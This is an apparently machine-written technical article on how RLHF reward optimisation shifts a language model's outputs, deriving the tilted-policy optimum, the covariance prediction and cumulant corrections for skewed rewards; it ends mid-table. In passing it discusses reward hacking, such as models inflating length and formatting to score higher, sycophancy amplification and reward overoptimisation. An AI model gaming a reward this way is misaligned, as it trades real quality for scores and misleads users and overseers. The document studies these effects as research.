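# Beyond first order: when covariance stops predicting what reward optimisation does to a model

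## How reward optimisation reweights a model's outputs, and what covariance predicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training. Developers collect human judgements about which of two replies is better, train a second model (the reward model) to give replies numerical scores in line with those judgements, and then train the language model to write replies that score higher. The score is only a stand-in for quality. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual problem, which is that long replies and replies full of headers and lists score well, so language models learn to produce more of them even when true quality stays the same.

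Under light optimisation against a reward, the average of any numerical feature of a model's replies, such as length, shifts in proportion to that feature's covariance with the reward across the replies the model already writes. (Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means.) Anyone optimising against a reward can therefore use samples and their scores to predict what else will change, without a training run. Wang and colleagues trace the same form to George Price's 1970 equation for natural selection and to Ryogo Kubo's 1966 work in statistical physics, where it is called linear response.

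The rule is also a first-order approximation, so it can fail when developers optimise hard, as they often do. How hard they can optimise before it fails depends on the shape of the reward's distribution. Explaining why requires the exact result that the rule approximates.

### The objective and its optimum

Fix a prompt. The base model, meaning the language model before optimisation, gives each possible output y a probability π₀(y), and the reward model gives it a score r(y). Training replaces π₀ with a new distribution π, which researchers call a policy. With reward as the only goal, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the base model and maximise

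average of r under π − (1/t) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If π keeps only the outputs that make up half of the base model's probability, in their original proportions, the divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The tilt strength t measures optimisation pressure, and its inverse, 1/t, is the KL coefficient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* explains that a larger coefficient keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves the optimiser less freedom to increase reward. Papers in this field write β for t about as often as for 1/t, so a "large β" can mean either strong or weak optimisation.

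The best policy has a closed form. Define the tilted policy as

πₜ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(t·r(y)) / Z(t), with Z(t) = E₀[exp(t·r)],

where E₀ is the average over the base model's outputs and Z(t) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = (1/t) · [log Z(t) + log(πₜ(y)/π₀(y))].

Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

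(1/t) · log Z(t) − (1/t) · KL(π ‖ πₜ).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so πₜ is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's text during generation, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and proves uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

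If one output scores one unit higher than another, tilting multiplies its odds against the other by exp(t). Outputs that the base model never produces stay at probability zero. Because t has units of inverse reward, doubling every score and halving t gives the same policy. Optimisation is therefore "light" when t times the standard deviation of the reward is small, whatever the value of t alone. All of this assumes that Z(t) is finite. That assumption fails at every positive t if the reward is heavy-tailed as defined in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), meaning that its upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

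Real training only approximates the tilted policy, because a neural network cannot adjust the probability of each output separately and developers stop training after a finite number of steps. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats the tilt as an idealisation that algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard choice for RLHF, should approach near convergence if the network is expressive enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes PPO as one way to approximately optimise the penalised objective.

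The effect of reward optimisation can also be estimated without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) weights a pool of base-model samples by exp(t·r), then uses the weighted pool to compute the average true reward and the KL divergence. The same weighting can estimate the average of any feature, in principle at any t. In practice, when t is large, a few top-scoring samples take nearly all the weight, and the estimate depends on them. A formula that uses only ordinary averages under the base model is more stable and also explains where the shift comes from.

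### The covariance prediction

Let f be a feature of an output: its length, say, or a 1 if it contains a header and a 0 if not. Its average under the tilted policy is

Eₜ[f] = E₀[f · exp(t·r)] / E₀[exp(t·r)].

Differentiate with respect to t. The quotient rule produces two terms, and each is an average under the tilted policy:

d/dt Eₜ[f] = Eₜ[f·r] − Eₜ[f] · Eₜ[r] = Covₜ(f, r).

Shapira and colleagues prove this as a lemma for any bounded feature. The slope of a feature's average at tilt strength t is its covariance with the reward, with both averages taken under the policy at that same t. To get the total shift, one would have to add up these slopes all the way from zero to t, which requires knowing the covariance under every policy along the way. The covariance prediction freezes it at its starting value instead:

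Eₜ[f] − E₀[f] ≈ t · Cov₀(f, r).

Shapira and colleagues also give an exact formula for the shift that uses only the base model, Cov₀(f, exp(t·r)) divided by Z(t). The covariance here is between the feature and the exponential of the reward, and the approximation replaces that exponential with a straight line.

If a fraction p of the base model's outputs have a yes-or-no feature, the covariance between that feature and the reward is p(1 − p) times the difference in mean reward between outputs with the feature and outputs without it. The frequency of a behaviour that the base model almost never or almost always shows will therefore hardly change at first, however much the reward favours that behaviour.

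The feature can also be the reward itself. The covariance of the reward with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative, so the mean reward never falls as t rises, and it rises slowly if the scores barely differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a theorem about training that agrees with this. When the reward varies little across the starting policy's outputs, the gradient of the objective nearly vanishes and the model's parameters stay close to their initial values.

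With many prompts, the tilt reweights the replies to each prompt separately, so one has to compute the covariance within each prompt and average the results. Pooling replies from all prompts would mix in differences between prompts, which optimisation cannot exploit, such as hard questions getting long answers and poor scores.

### How the prediction does in real training runs

Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on six versions of a small language model (1.7 billion parameters), each already trained with 600 steps of reinforcement learning. They edited the reward model to raise or lower the value it places on headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources, then trained for another 200 steps. Each feature should move in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, relative to a control run whose reward model was retrained the same way but without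 an edit. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each of 200 prompts, scored them with the old and new reward models, and fixed every forecast before the first run.

The main analysis covers six of the eight edits. A rule fixed beforehand excluded the other two because reply length kept growing towards the maximum. For 20 of the 24 combinations of edit and formatting feature, the forecast had the same sign at all six starting points, and all 20 moved in the forecast direction. For headers, list markers and length, the forecast accounted for 82% of the change after the researchers standardised each feature. They repeated the experiment with GRPO, an algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of replies. All 22 combinations whose forecast sign was the same at every starting point again moved in the forecast direction, and the forecast accounted for 75% of the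 change.

These results are good, but they concern only direction and relative size. Wang and colleagues obtained the absolute size by fitting the multiplier in front of the covariance to the outcome. In theory, this multiplier is t, which was 200 in these runs, but the fitted values were 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length. After 200 steps, the policies had moved between a fifth and a quarter of the distance that a frozen covariance implies at the optimum.

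Covariance can get the direction right even when training stops far short of the optimum, because each update also moves a feature in proportion to its covariance with the reward. Suppose that a single training step multiplies each output's probability by exp(η·r) and renormalises, with η a small learning rate. By the same calculation as before, the feature's average moves by about η times its current covariance with the reward. Early in training, then, the multiplier is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, and the KL coefficient has little effect. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues ran an edit that favoured formatting at t = 100, 200 and 400, the initial speed of the response was about the same each time. The eventual response grew with t, from 3.9 to 6.0 to 7.4 extra formatting elements per reply, but it did not quite double, whereas the linear rule at the optimum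 predicts a fourfold rise. They conjecture that training contains a hidden extra pull towards the starting policy, perhaps from finite step sizes or from the clipping of updates. A covariance that shrinks as the policy moves would also flatten the response, and the two explanations are hard to separate from outside.

Covariances change during reward optimisation. In a follow-up with rewards for formatting raised in some runs and cut in others, Wang and colleagues measured the covariance again after 400 steps. At t = 50, the covariance between formatting and the cut had grown to 2.08 times its original size. At t = 200, it had changed sign at all three starting points, and they do not yet know why. In the runs with a raised reward at t = 50, it had fallen to 0.68 of its starting value, about as far as in the control runs. The prediction's weak point is that it treats the covariance as fixed,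 and this analysis, though exploratory, measures how much the covariance changes.

### Cumulants: the terms that the prediction drops

For the exact tilted policy, one can compute how the covariance changes from the base model's own outputs. The tool is the logarithm of the normalising constant,

K(t) = log Z(t) = log E₀[exp(t·r)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24 + …

The coefficients κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on are the cumulants of the reward. κ₁ is its mean and κ₂ its variance. κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the upper tail is longer. Dividing it by the cube of the standard deviation gives the skewness. κ₄ is the average fourth power of the deviation minus 3κ₂². Dividing it by κ₂² gives the excess kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur compared with a normal distribution. Here the cumulants describe the spread of one score across many outputs,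 whereas *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the same four for the spread of scores that an uncertain reward model might give to one output.

The first derivative of K(t) is the mean reward under the tilted policy πₜ, and the second is the variance of the reward under πₜ. The mean reward therefore rises by κ₂t + κ₃t²/2 + κ₄t³/6 + …. The covariance prediction keeps only the first term. Dandapanthula and colleagues use these two derivatives to bound the loss from a wrong reward.

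Other features follow the same pattern. Differentiate Covₜ(f, r) once more with respect to t, and the result is the average under πₜ of the feature's deviation times the squared deviation of the reward. Its value at t = 0 is

k(f,r,r) = E₀[(f − E₀[f]) · (r − E₀[r])²].

This is a joint cumulant, the counterpart of κ₃ for a feature and two copies of the reward. Another derivative gives k(f,r,r,r), which is the average of the feature's deviation times the cubed reward deviation, minus 3·Cov₀(f,r)·κ₂. Taylor's theorem then assembles the full series:

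Eₜ[f] − E₀[f] = t·Cov₀(f,r) + (t²/2)·k(f,r,r) + (t³/6)·k(f,r,r,r) + …

The second term is usually the first to make the covariance prediction fail. In it, k(f,r,r) is the covariance between the feature and the squared distance of the reward from its mean. It is positive when the feature is more common among outputs with unusually high or low rewards than among middling ones. Suppose that jokes occur mainly in a model's best and worst replies, equally often in each. Jokes then have zero covariance with the reward, so covariance predicts no change in their frequency. But optimisation discards the bad replies and multiplies the good ones, so jokes become more frequent. The t² term accounts for this increase, and with a strongly skewed reward it can become larger than the first term at modest t.

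For many rewards, the series converges only up to some finite tilt strength, its radius of convergence. Past that point, adding terms makes the approximation worse, even though the tilted policy and its averages are still well defined.

### Why distance starts at second order

The same function K(t) gives the distance that the policy has travelled. For the tilted policy, log(πₜ(y)/π₀(y)) is t·r(y) − K(t), and the mean reward under πₜ is K′(t). Averaging gives

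KL(πₜ ‖ π₀) = t·K′(t) − K(t) = κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/3 + κ₄t⁴/8 + …

The mean κ₁ drops out because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the KL divergence. Differentiating t·K′(t) − K(t) gives t·K″(t), so the KL divergence is also the integral, from zero to t, of the tilt strength times the variance of the reward at that strength. A special case of an integral in Dandapanthula and colleagues' proof gives the same result.

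The KL divergence from the base model has no term proportional to t. It is zero at the base model and positive everywhere else, so its slope there is zero. A feature's average normally has no minimum at that point, so for small t it shifts roughly in proportion to t. A little optimisation can therefore shift the average while barely increasing the KL divergence. Halving a small t roughly halves the shift but cuts the divergence by about three quarters.

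The same contrast appears in early RLHF experiments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The paper's explanation is that, for small changes to the model, KL divergence grows quadratically and reward grows linearly, since the starting model had not been optimised for reward. It concludes that most of RLHF training appears to stay within this range of small changes. A linear trend doesn't establish this, because it constrains only the reward's own cumulants. If those beyond the second are small, the trend can continue even after large changes. By then, other features' covariance with the reward may have changed considerably, because that depends on their joint cumulants with the reward.

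### An example with three outputs

A model answers a prompt in one of three ways. It writes a plain paragraph (score 0) with probability 0.6, a list (score 1) with probability 0.3, or a list under headers (score 2) with probability 0.1. The feature is the presence of headers.

Under the base model, the reward has mean 0.5 and variance 0.45. Replies with headers have an average reward of 2, and the others have an average of 1/3, so the covariance between headers and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 5/3 = 0.15. The next two joint cumulants are k(f,r,r) = 0.18 and k(f,r,r,r) = 0.105. Multiplying the three probabilities by 1, exp(t) and exp(2t) and renormalising gives the exact reweighted probabilities.

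| Rise in the share of replies with headers | t = 0.2 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0337 | 0.243 |
| Covariance prediction | 0.0300 | 0.150 |
| With the t² term | 0.0336 | 0.240 |
| With the t² and t³ terms | 0.0337 | 0.258 |
| KL divergence from the base model (nats) | 0.0098 | 0.297 |

The covariance prediction is 11% too low at t = 0.2 and well over a third too low at t = 1. By then the three probabilities have become 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, headers are no longer rare, and their covariance with the reward has risen from 0.15 to 0.32. Adding the t² term removes almost all of the error. Adding the t³ term as well makes the prediction too high, so extra terms do not always improve it.

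The error also changes sign. As headers become more common, fewer replies without them remain, and the covariance falls back towards zero. The linear prediction keeps rising at the same rate, and at t = 7 it would put the share of replies with headers at 115%.

### Predicting at a known tilt and at a known distance

So far we have treated t as given, which suits a developer who has chosen a KL coefficient and trusts the optimiser to reach the optimum. In many real projects, the KL divergence from the original model is the more reliable number. Practitioners speak of a "KL budget", as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts it, and Kwa and colleagues point out that training code often adjusts the coefficient during a run to keep the KL divergence near a target. No single t applies throughout such a run.

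The prediction has a second form for this case. To leading order the KL divergence is t²·κ₂/2, so t is about √(2·KL) divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Substituting this into t·Cov₀(f,r) gives

shift in f ≈ (correlation of f and r) × (standard deviation of f) × √(2·KL).

The reward's units have cancelled, so we can compare runs whose reward models are scaled differently. At the same small distance, optimising f directly would raise its average by its standard deviation times √(2·KL), which is the largest increase any policy at that distance can achieve to leading order. The correlation is the fraction of this maximum by which f's average changes as a side effect of optimising r.

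The formula uses the KL divergence of whole outputs, but training software often logs it per token (a token is a word or part of one), as it did in Wang and colleagues' runs. For a 500-token reply, the whole-output figure is 500 times the per-token figure, and using the wrong one changes the predicted shift by a factor of about 22.

Even a correct value for either quantity does not determine the outcome of a single run. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which compares a new training algorithm with PPO, the researchers varied the KL coefficient and plotted the final reward against the final KL divergence. The reward did not rise steadily with the divergence, and they interpreted this as a sign of considerable statistical noise in training. Under the exact tilt, by contrast, t determines both the KL divergence and the mean reward, and both increase with t.

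The two forms of the prediction agree for small shifts but diverge for larger ones. In the three-output example, the correlation between headers and reward is 0.745 and the standard deviation of the feature is 0.3. At the distance the policy reaches when t = 0.2, the KL form predicts a rise of 0.0313 and the form that uses the known tilt predicts 0.0300, while the actual rise is 0.0337. At the distance for t = 1, the predictions are 0.172 and 0.150, and the actual rise is 0.243. The KL form is more accurate here because the reward's positive skewness, which makes the covariance grow, also increases the distance the policy moves, which raises the KL form's estimate. If the feature's covariance with the reward had shrunk under the same tilt, the extra distance would have moved the estimate further from the actual rise.

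## Normally distributed rewards: where the prediction is exact

If the base model's rewards are normally distributed, the covariance prediction for the mean reward is exact at every tilt strength, because optimisation doesn't change the variance of the reward. The prediction fails when the covariance changes as the policy moves.

Write μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. The density at a reward r is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/2σ²), and tilting multiplies it by exp(t·r). Completing the square in the exponent gives

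−(r − μ)²/2σ² + t·r = −(r − μ − tσ²)²/2σ² + μt + σ²t²/2.

The first term on the right belongs to a normal distribution with mean μ + tσ² and the old variance σ². The other two terms don't depend on r, so they make up the logarithm of the normalising constant, K(t) = μt + σ²t²/2. The cumulant series therefore stops at the variance, and κ₃, κ₄ and all later cumulants are zero. The mean reward rises by tσ², and the formula tK′(t) − K(t) puts the KL divergence at σ²t²/2. Eliminating t gives the square-root law:

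gain in mean reward = σ · √(2·KL).

A gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of 0.5 nats, a gain of two requires 2 nats, and a gain of three requires 4.5. The same formula holds for the average gain and average divergence over many prompts if the reward is normal within each prompt. The standard deviation can vary between prompts, in which case σ is the root mean square of the separate standard deviations.

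This law is exact when the reward is normally distributed. For other rewards, *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an error of order δ for a small KL budget δ.

A language model's reward is never exactly normal, because the model can write only finitely many replies of a given maximum length and one of them must score highest. The approximation can still be good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that optimised scores eventually grew roughly linearly with √KL, although a straight line fitted best-of-n sampling poorly. But the distribution has to be close to normal around tσ standard deviations above the old mean, where the tilted policy puts its probability. At tσ = 3, half of the tilted policy's replies score above a level that only 0.13% of the base model's replies reach. A thousand samples from the base model would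 contain one or two such replies, so a histogram of them is weak evidence of whether the approximation holds that far out.

### Features that are jointly normal with the reward

Now take a feature f, such as length, that is jointly normal with the reward. It splits into a part that is linear in the reward and a remainder e that is independent of it:

f = E₀[f] + (Cov₀(f,r)/σ²)·(r − μ) + e.

Tilting changes only how often each reward occurs, so the remainder keeps its distribution. The reward's mean rises by tσ², so the feature's mean shifts by exactly t·Cov₀(f,r). The variance of f and its covariance with the reward do not change. Suppose replies average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with the reward. The average rises to 330 words at tσ = 1 and 360 at tσ = 2, while the standard deviation stays at 100. The form of the prediction that uses the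 KL divergence is also exact, so it no longer matters which of the two quantities the developer knows.

The feature can also be the true reward. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy reward equal to a normal true reward plus independent normal noise. They show that the expected true reward is then a linear function of the proxy, with slope

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

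If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. In this model, the true reward can never fall as the proxy rises. It did fall in the researchers' experiments, so they conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise caused the drop.

The effect of the noise depends on whether the developer fixes t or the KL divergence. The covariance between the proxy and the true reward equals the variance of the true reward, so at a given t the true reward rises by as much as if the developer had optimised it directly. However, the noise increases the KL divergence, which doubles if the noise and the true reward have equal variances. In that case, the gain in true reward at a given KL divergence is 71% of what direct optimisation would achieve.

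*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) measures the damage from using an approximate reward by distance from the ideal policy, which is tilted by the true reward. If the two rewards are jointly normal, tilting by the approximate one leaves a fraction 1 − R² of the KL divergence between the base model and the ideal policy, where 1 − R² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true reward. If R² is 0.8, a fifth of the divergence remains, whatever the tilt strength. If the error varies as much as the true reward, R² is zero, and the tilted policy has a higher true reward than the base model but is just as far from the ideal policy.

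All of this requires a normal reward, and normally distributed outputs don't guarantee one. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, works out the case where the output is a normally distributed number x, with mean m and variance s², and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at a target a. The tilted distribution is again normal, but its variance shrinks to s²/(1 + 2ts²). Its mean moves towards the target by

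2ts²·(a − m)/(1 + 2ts²).

The covariance prediction is only the numerator. With m = 0, s = 1 and a = 1, it puts the mean exactly on target at t = 0.5, but the true mean is only halfway there. At t = 1 it predicts a mean of 2, while the true value is 2/3. Higher-order terms can't correct the prediction at t = 1, because the expansion in powers of t is a geometric series that converges only for t below 0.5.

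### The largest gain possible at a given distance

The tilted policy is optimal, so no policy at the same distance can have a higher mean reward. The square-root law is therefore an upper bound for every optimisation method when the reward is normal. A direct proof also shows how far this bound extends to other rewards.

For any policy π, the penalised objective equals (1/t)·K(t) minus a KL divergence, as the derivation of the tilted policy showed. Dropping that last divergence, which can't be negative, leaves the entropy inequality:

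average of r under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀)/t + K(t)/t.

For a normal reward, substitute K(t) = μt + σ²t²/2 and subtract μ from both sides:

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The inequality holds for every positive t, and the policy π need not be a tilted one. The first term is large when t is small, and the second is large when t is large. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = √(2·KL)/σ, and at that value the bound is σ√(2·KL), exactly the gain of the tilted policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this argument in a model with normal true rewards, and traces the square root to work by Daniel Russo and James Zou (2016) on selection bias in data analysis.

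The proof needs only an upper limit on K(t). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) calls a reward sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if K(t) − μt is at most σ²t²/2 for every t, positive or negative. The same bound holds for all such rewards, including every bounded reward. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed this bound. It can be exceeded if the reward has a fatter upper tail. For "sub-gamma" rewards, whose tails lie between those of the normal and exponential distributions, Mroueh's bound has an additional term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

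The σ in this bound is often larger than the standard deviation. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 0.67, and at t = 1 the policy is 0.297 nats from the base model. Multiplying 0.67 by √(2·KL) gives 0.517, but the mean reward rises by 0.564. A variance factor of 1 is large enough for any reward between 0 and 2, and it gives a valid ceiling of 0.771. With the measured standard deviation, the formula gives only an estimate of the gain, which a positively skewed reward can exceed.

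A normally distributed reward achieves the square-root bound at every distance from the base model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* when they call the bound non-achievable, though the exact formula they offer in its place is correct. It gives the gain as 1/t times the sum of the KL divergences between the base model and the tilted policy, one in each direction. *BRAT* (2026), a paper on repeated rounds of training, writes both divergences as integrals of the reward's variance along the path from the base model to the tilted policy. For a normal reward that variance is constant, so both integrals equal σ²t²/2 and the formula gives a gain of tσ², which is the square-root law.

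### Yes-or-no features of a normal reward

Even when the reward is normally distributed, some features shift nonlinearly in t. For example, suppose a feature is 1 if a reply scores more than two standard deviations above the base mean and 0 otherwise. About 2.3% of the base model's replies have this feature. Tilting moves the whole distribution up by tσ standard deviations, but the threshold is fixed. At tσ = 1, the threshold is one standard deviation above the new mean, and 15.9% of replies exceed it. At tσ = 2, half of replies do.

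The covariance between this feature and the reward is σ times the height of the standard normal curve at 2, or 0.054σ. The covariance prediction is therefore 7.7% at tσ = 1 and 13% at tσ = 2. The table repeats the calculation for thresholds at the mean and at four standard deviations.

| Share of replies above the threshold | Base model | tσ = 0.5 | tσ = 1 | tσ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the mean: exact | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
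| Threshold at the mean: predicted | 50% | 70% | 90% | 130% |
| Two standard deviations: exact | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 50% |
| Two standard deviations: predicted | 2.3% | 5.0% | 7.7% | 13% |
| Four standard deviations: exact | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Four standard deviations: predicted | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.017% | 0.03% |
| KL divergence from the base model (nats) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |

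The prediction has the largest relative error for the rarest feature. A behaviour that appears in one base-model reply in 30,000 appears in one in 44 at tσ = 2, about 76 times the predicted rate. Because the reward is normally distributed, its own cumulants above the second are all zero, so the error comes entirely from the joint cumulants of the feature with the reward. When the feature's threshold is *a* standard deviations above the mean, the t² term of the series is *a*·tσ/2 times the first term. The two terms are equal at tσ = 1 when *a* = 2, and at tσ = 0.5 when *a* = 4.

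The first-order prediction has a simple correction when a yes-or-no feature depends on a normally distributed quantity. Suppose that a reply contains a joke whenever an underlying tendency is more than a standard deviations above its original mean, and that this tendency is jointly normal with the reward, with correlation ρ. Optimisation then raises the tendency's mean by exactly ρtσ standard deviations, and the new frequency of jokes is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a − ρtσ. With a base rate of 2.3%, a correlation of 0.5 and tσ = 2, the frequency is 15.9%. The tendency is unobserved, but its correlation with the reward can be estimated by dividing the covariance between jokes and reward by σ times the height of the standard normal curve at a. The weakness of this method is that it assumes normality, which we can't check with ordinary samples when the behaviour is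 rare.

### Why a skewness term cannot stand alone

Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that if a random variable has only finitely many non-zero cumulants, all its cumulants after the second are zero. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) includes a proof. A reward that varies at all is therefore either normal or has infinitely many non-zero cumulants. The mean reward can't follow an exact quadratic in t, because that would require a skewed reward whose later cumulants are all zero.

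The reward's third cumulant κ₃, which measures skewness, can't be its last non-zero cumulant. If it were, the variance of the reward under the tilted policy would be σ² + κ₃t, which is negative for some t.

Adding only a kurtosis term also fails. A negative κ₄ again makes the variance negative at large t. With a positive κ₄, the distribution would be symmetric about its mean, and the average of cos(b·(r − μ)) would equal exp(−σ²b²/2 + κ₄b⁴/24). This is impossible because the exponential exceeds 1 for large b, while an average of cosines is at most 1.

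Any correction to the covariance prediction that stops after skewness or kurtosis therefore always omits later non-zero terms. *Staying positive* (2026), a physics paper on random noise, draws the same conclusion about finite polynomial corrections to normal noise. A truncated correction can still be very accurate at small t, as the t² term was in the three-output example. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the missing terms, and the first few terms after the cutoff may be zero. *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't determine how many zero cumulants in a row can follow a non-zero one.

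The theorem also limits when Gao and colleagues' linear relation between proxy and true reward can hold. *Measuring Information from Moments* (2021) uses the theorem to study the best estimate of a quantity from a reading with added normal noise. That estimate is a polynomial in the reading only if the quantity is normal or constant. If the noise in a proxy is normal but the true reward varies and is not normal, the expected true reward given the proxy is not a linear function of the proxy or any other polynomial in it.

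For a negatively skewed reward, the truncated series must be wrong beyond a definite point. If the skewness is −0.5 and the series stops at the skewness term, the predicted variance under the tilted policy reaches zero at tσ = 2. Past that point, the series predicts that more optimisation lowers the mean reward, which can't happen under an exact tilt.

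## Skewed rewards: how fast the error grows

Skewness and excess kurtosis usually determine whether the covariance prediction is too high or too low under light optimisation, and roughly how far the policy can move before the error matters. They don't describe a non-normal reward exactly, because no finite set of cumulants can.

### Corrections for skewness and kurtosis

Measure the gain in mean reward in standard deviations of the base model's reward, and write u = tσ for the tilt strength in matching units. Let g be the skewness and k (without brackets, to keep it apart from the joint cumulants) the excess kurtosis. The series for the mean reward becomes

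gain/σ = u + g·u²/2 + k·u³/6 + …

The higher-order terms correct for changes in the reward's variance as the policy moves. The third cumulant is the rate at which the variance changes with t, and the fourth is the rate at which the third changes. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari, 2025) derives the same chain for populations under natural selection, with fitness in place of reward. The variance of fitness grows under selection if the skewness is positive, although biologists usually think of selection as using up variation. A symmetric distribution with positive excess kurtosis becomes positively skewed as selection proceeds, so kurtosis also affects the mean, but more slowly.

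Theoretical work often leaves these terms unevaluated. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) steer generative models with a learned mixture of easily computed rewards and bound the resulting gain in true reward to first order in t, with a remainder of order t². The second-order term of the gain itself is t²/2 times the joint cumulant of the true reward with two copies of the optimised one. If the two rewards are the same, this is the skewness term above.

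Now suppose that the developer knows the KL divergence instead of t. In the same units, the earlier series for the divergence is

KL = u²/2 + g·u³/3 + k·u⁴/8 + …

Let x = √(2·KL), which is the gain that the KL form of the prediction gives, in standard deviations. Taking the square root of the series and solving for u gives

u = x − g·x²/3 + (5g²/18 − k/8)·x³ + …

Substituting this into the gain gives

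gain/σ = x + g·x²/6 + (3k − 4g²)·x³/72 + …

In the KL form, the skewness term in the error is a third as large as it is at known t. At a given tilt, skewness changes the gain by g·u²/2 and x by g·u²/3, so the KL form accounts for two thirds of the change in the gain. For a symmetric reward, the KL form accounts for three quarters of the extra gain due to kurtosis, so its error is a quarter as large as at known t.

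### When the error reaches 10%

When t is known, skewness causes a relative error of |g|·u/2 to leading order. The error reaches 10% at u = 0.2/|g|, or a KL divergence of about 0.02/g² nats. When the KL divergence is known instead, the relative error is |g|·x/6 and reaches 10% at about 0.18/g² nats. This KL divergence is nine times larger because the error is three times smaller and the divergence grows with the square of the distance x.

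| Skewness (either sign) | 10% error if t is known | 10% error if KL is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 nats | 2.9 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.08 nats | 0.72 nats |
| 1 | 0.02 nats | 0.18 nats |
| 2 | 0.005 nats | 0.045 nats |

If the skewness is close to zero, kurtosis sets the limit instead. For a symmetric reward with excess kurtosis k, the corresponding thresholds are 0.3/|k| nats at known t and 1.2/|k| nats at known KL. The 2.9 nats in the table is therefore safe only if the excess kurtosis is also small.

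*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured the shape of actual reward distributions by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for true quality, score 8,192 replies to each of four prompts. The prompts were chosen without looking at the rewards. All four distributions had negative skewness, between −0.75 and −0.22. For the most skewed prompt, the rule gives 0.036 nats at known t and 0.32 nats at known KL. For the least skewed, it gives 0.41 and 3.7 nats. Four prompts are too few to establish what is typical, and a developer would optimise against a different, usually smaller, reward model. Still, this spread shows that no single KL threshold suits every prompt, even with the same language model and reward model.

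The rule covers only the mean of the reward itself. For another feature f, the number that plays the role of skewness at known t is

h = k(f,r,r) / (σ · Cov₀(f,r)),

which equals g if f is the reward. The relative error is then about h·u/2 at known t and (h/2 − g/3)·x at known KL. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the reward has a skewness of 0.99, but h for the presence of headers is 1.79. The formulas put a 10% error in the forecast for headers at 0.006 nats if t is known and 0.016 nats if KL is known. For the mean reward they give 0.02 and 0.18 nats. A developer who checked the KL form only against the reward could therefore trust it about ten times too far for headers.

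Knowing the KL divergence also does not always help. With a positively skewed reward, the KL form is less accurate than the known-t form for any feature whose h is below g/3. The jokes in the earlier example have no covariance with the reward, so their h is infinite.

These thresholds are themselves leading-order estimates. In the three-score example, the threshold is 0.18 nats, but at 0.297 nats the KL form is still only 8% below the actual gain in mean reward, because the scores cannot exceed 2 and this ceiling starts to offset the skewness.

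### An exponential reward

When the reward is exponentially distributed, every quantity has a closed form, so we can trace the whole course of the failure. Suppose the base model's rewards have density exp(−r) for r above zero. Half the replies score below 0.69, and about one in 150 scores above 5. The mean and standard deviation are both 1, the skewness is 2 and the excess kurtosis is 6.

Tilting changes the density to a multiple of exp(−(1 − t)·r), which is again exponential, with mean 1/(1 − t). Subtracting the old mean gives

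gain = t/(1 − t).

The normalising constant is Z(t) = 1/(1 − t), and the formula tK′(t) − K(t) then gives

KL = gain − log(1 + gain).

The covariance prediction for the gain is t, which is too low by exactly a fraction t of the actual gain. At t = 0.1, only 0.006 nats from the base model, the prediction is 10% too low. The KL form reaches the same error at 0.053 nats. The leading-order rule puts these two points at 0.005 and 0.045 nats, both slightly too early.

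| t | KL (nats) | Actual gain | Predicted from t | Predicted from KL | Predicted from KL with the skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.111 |
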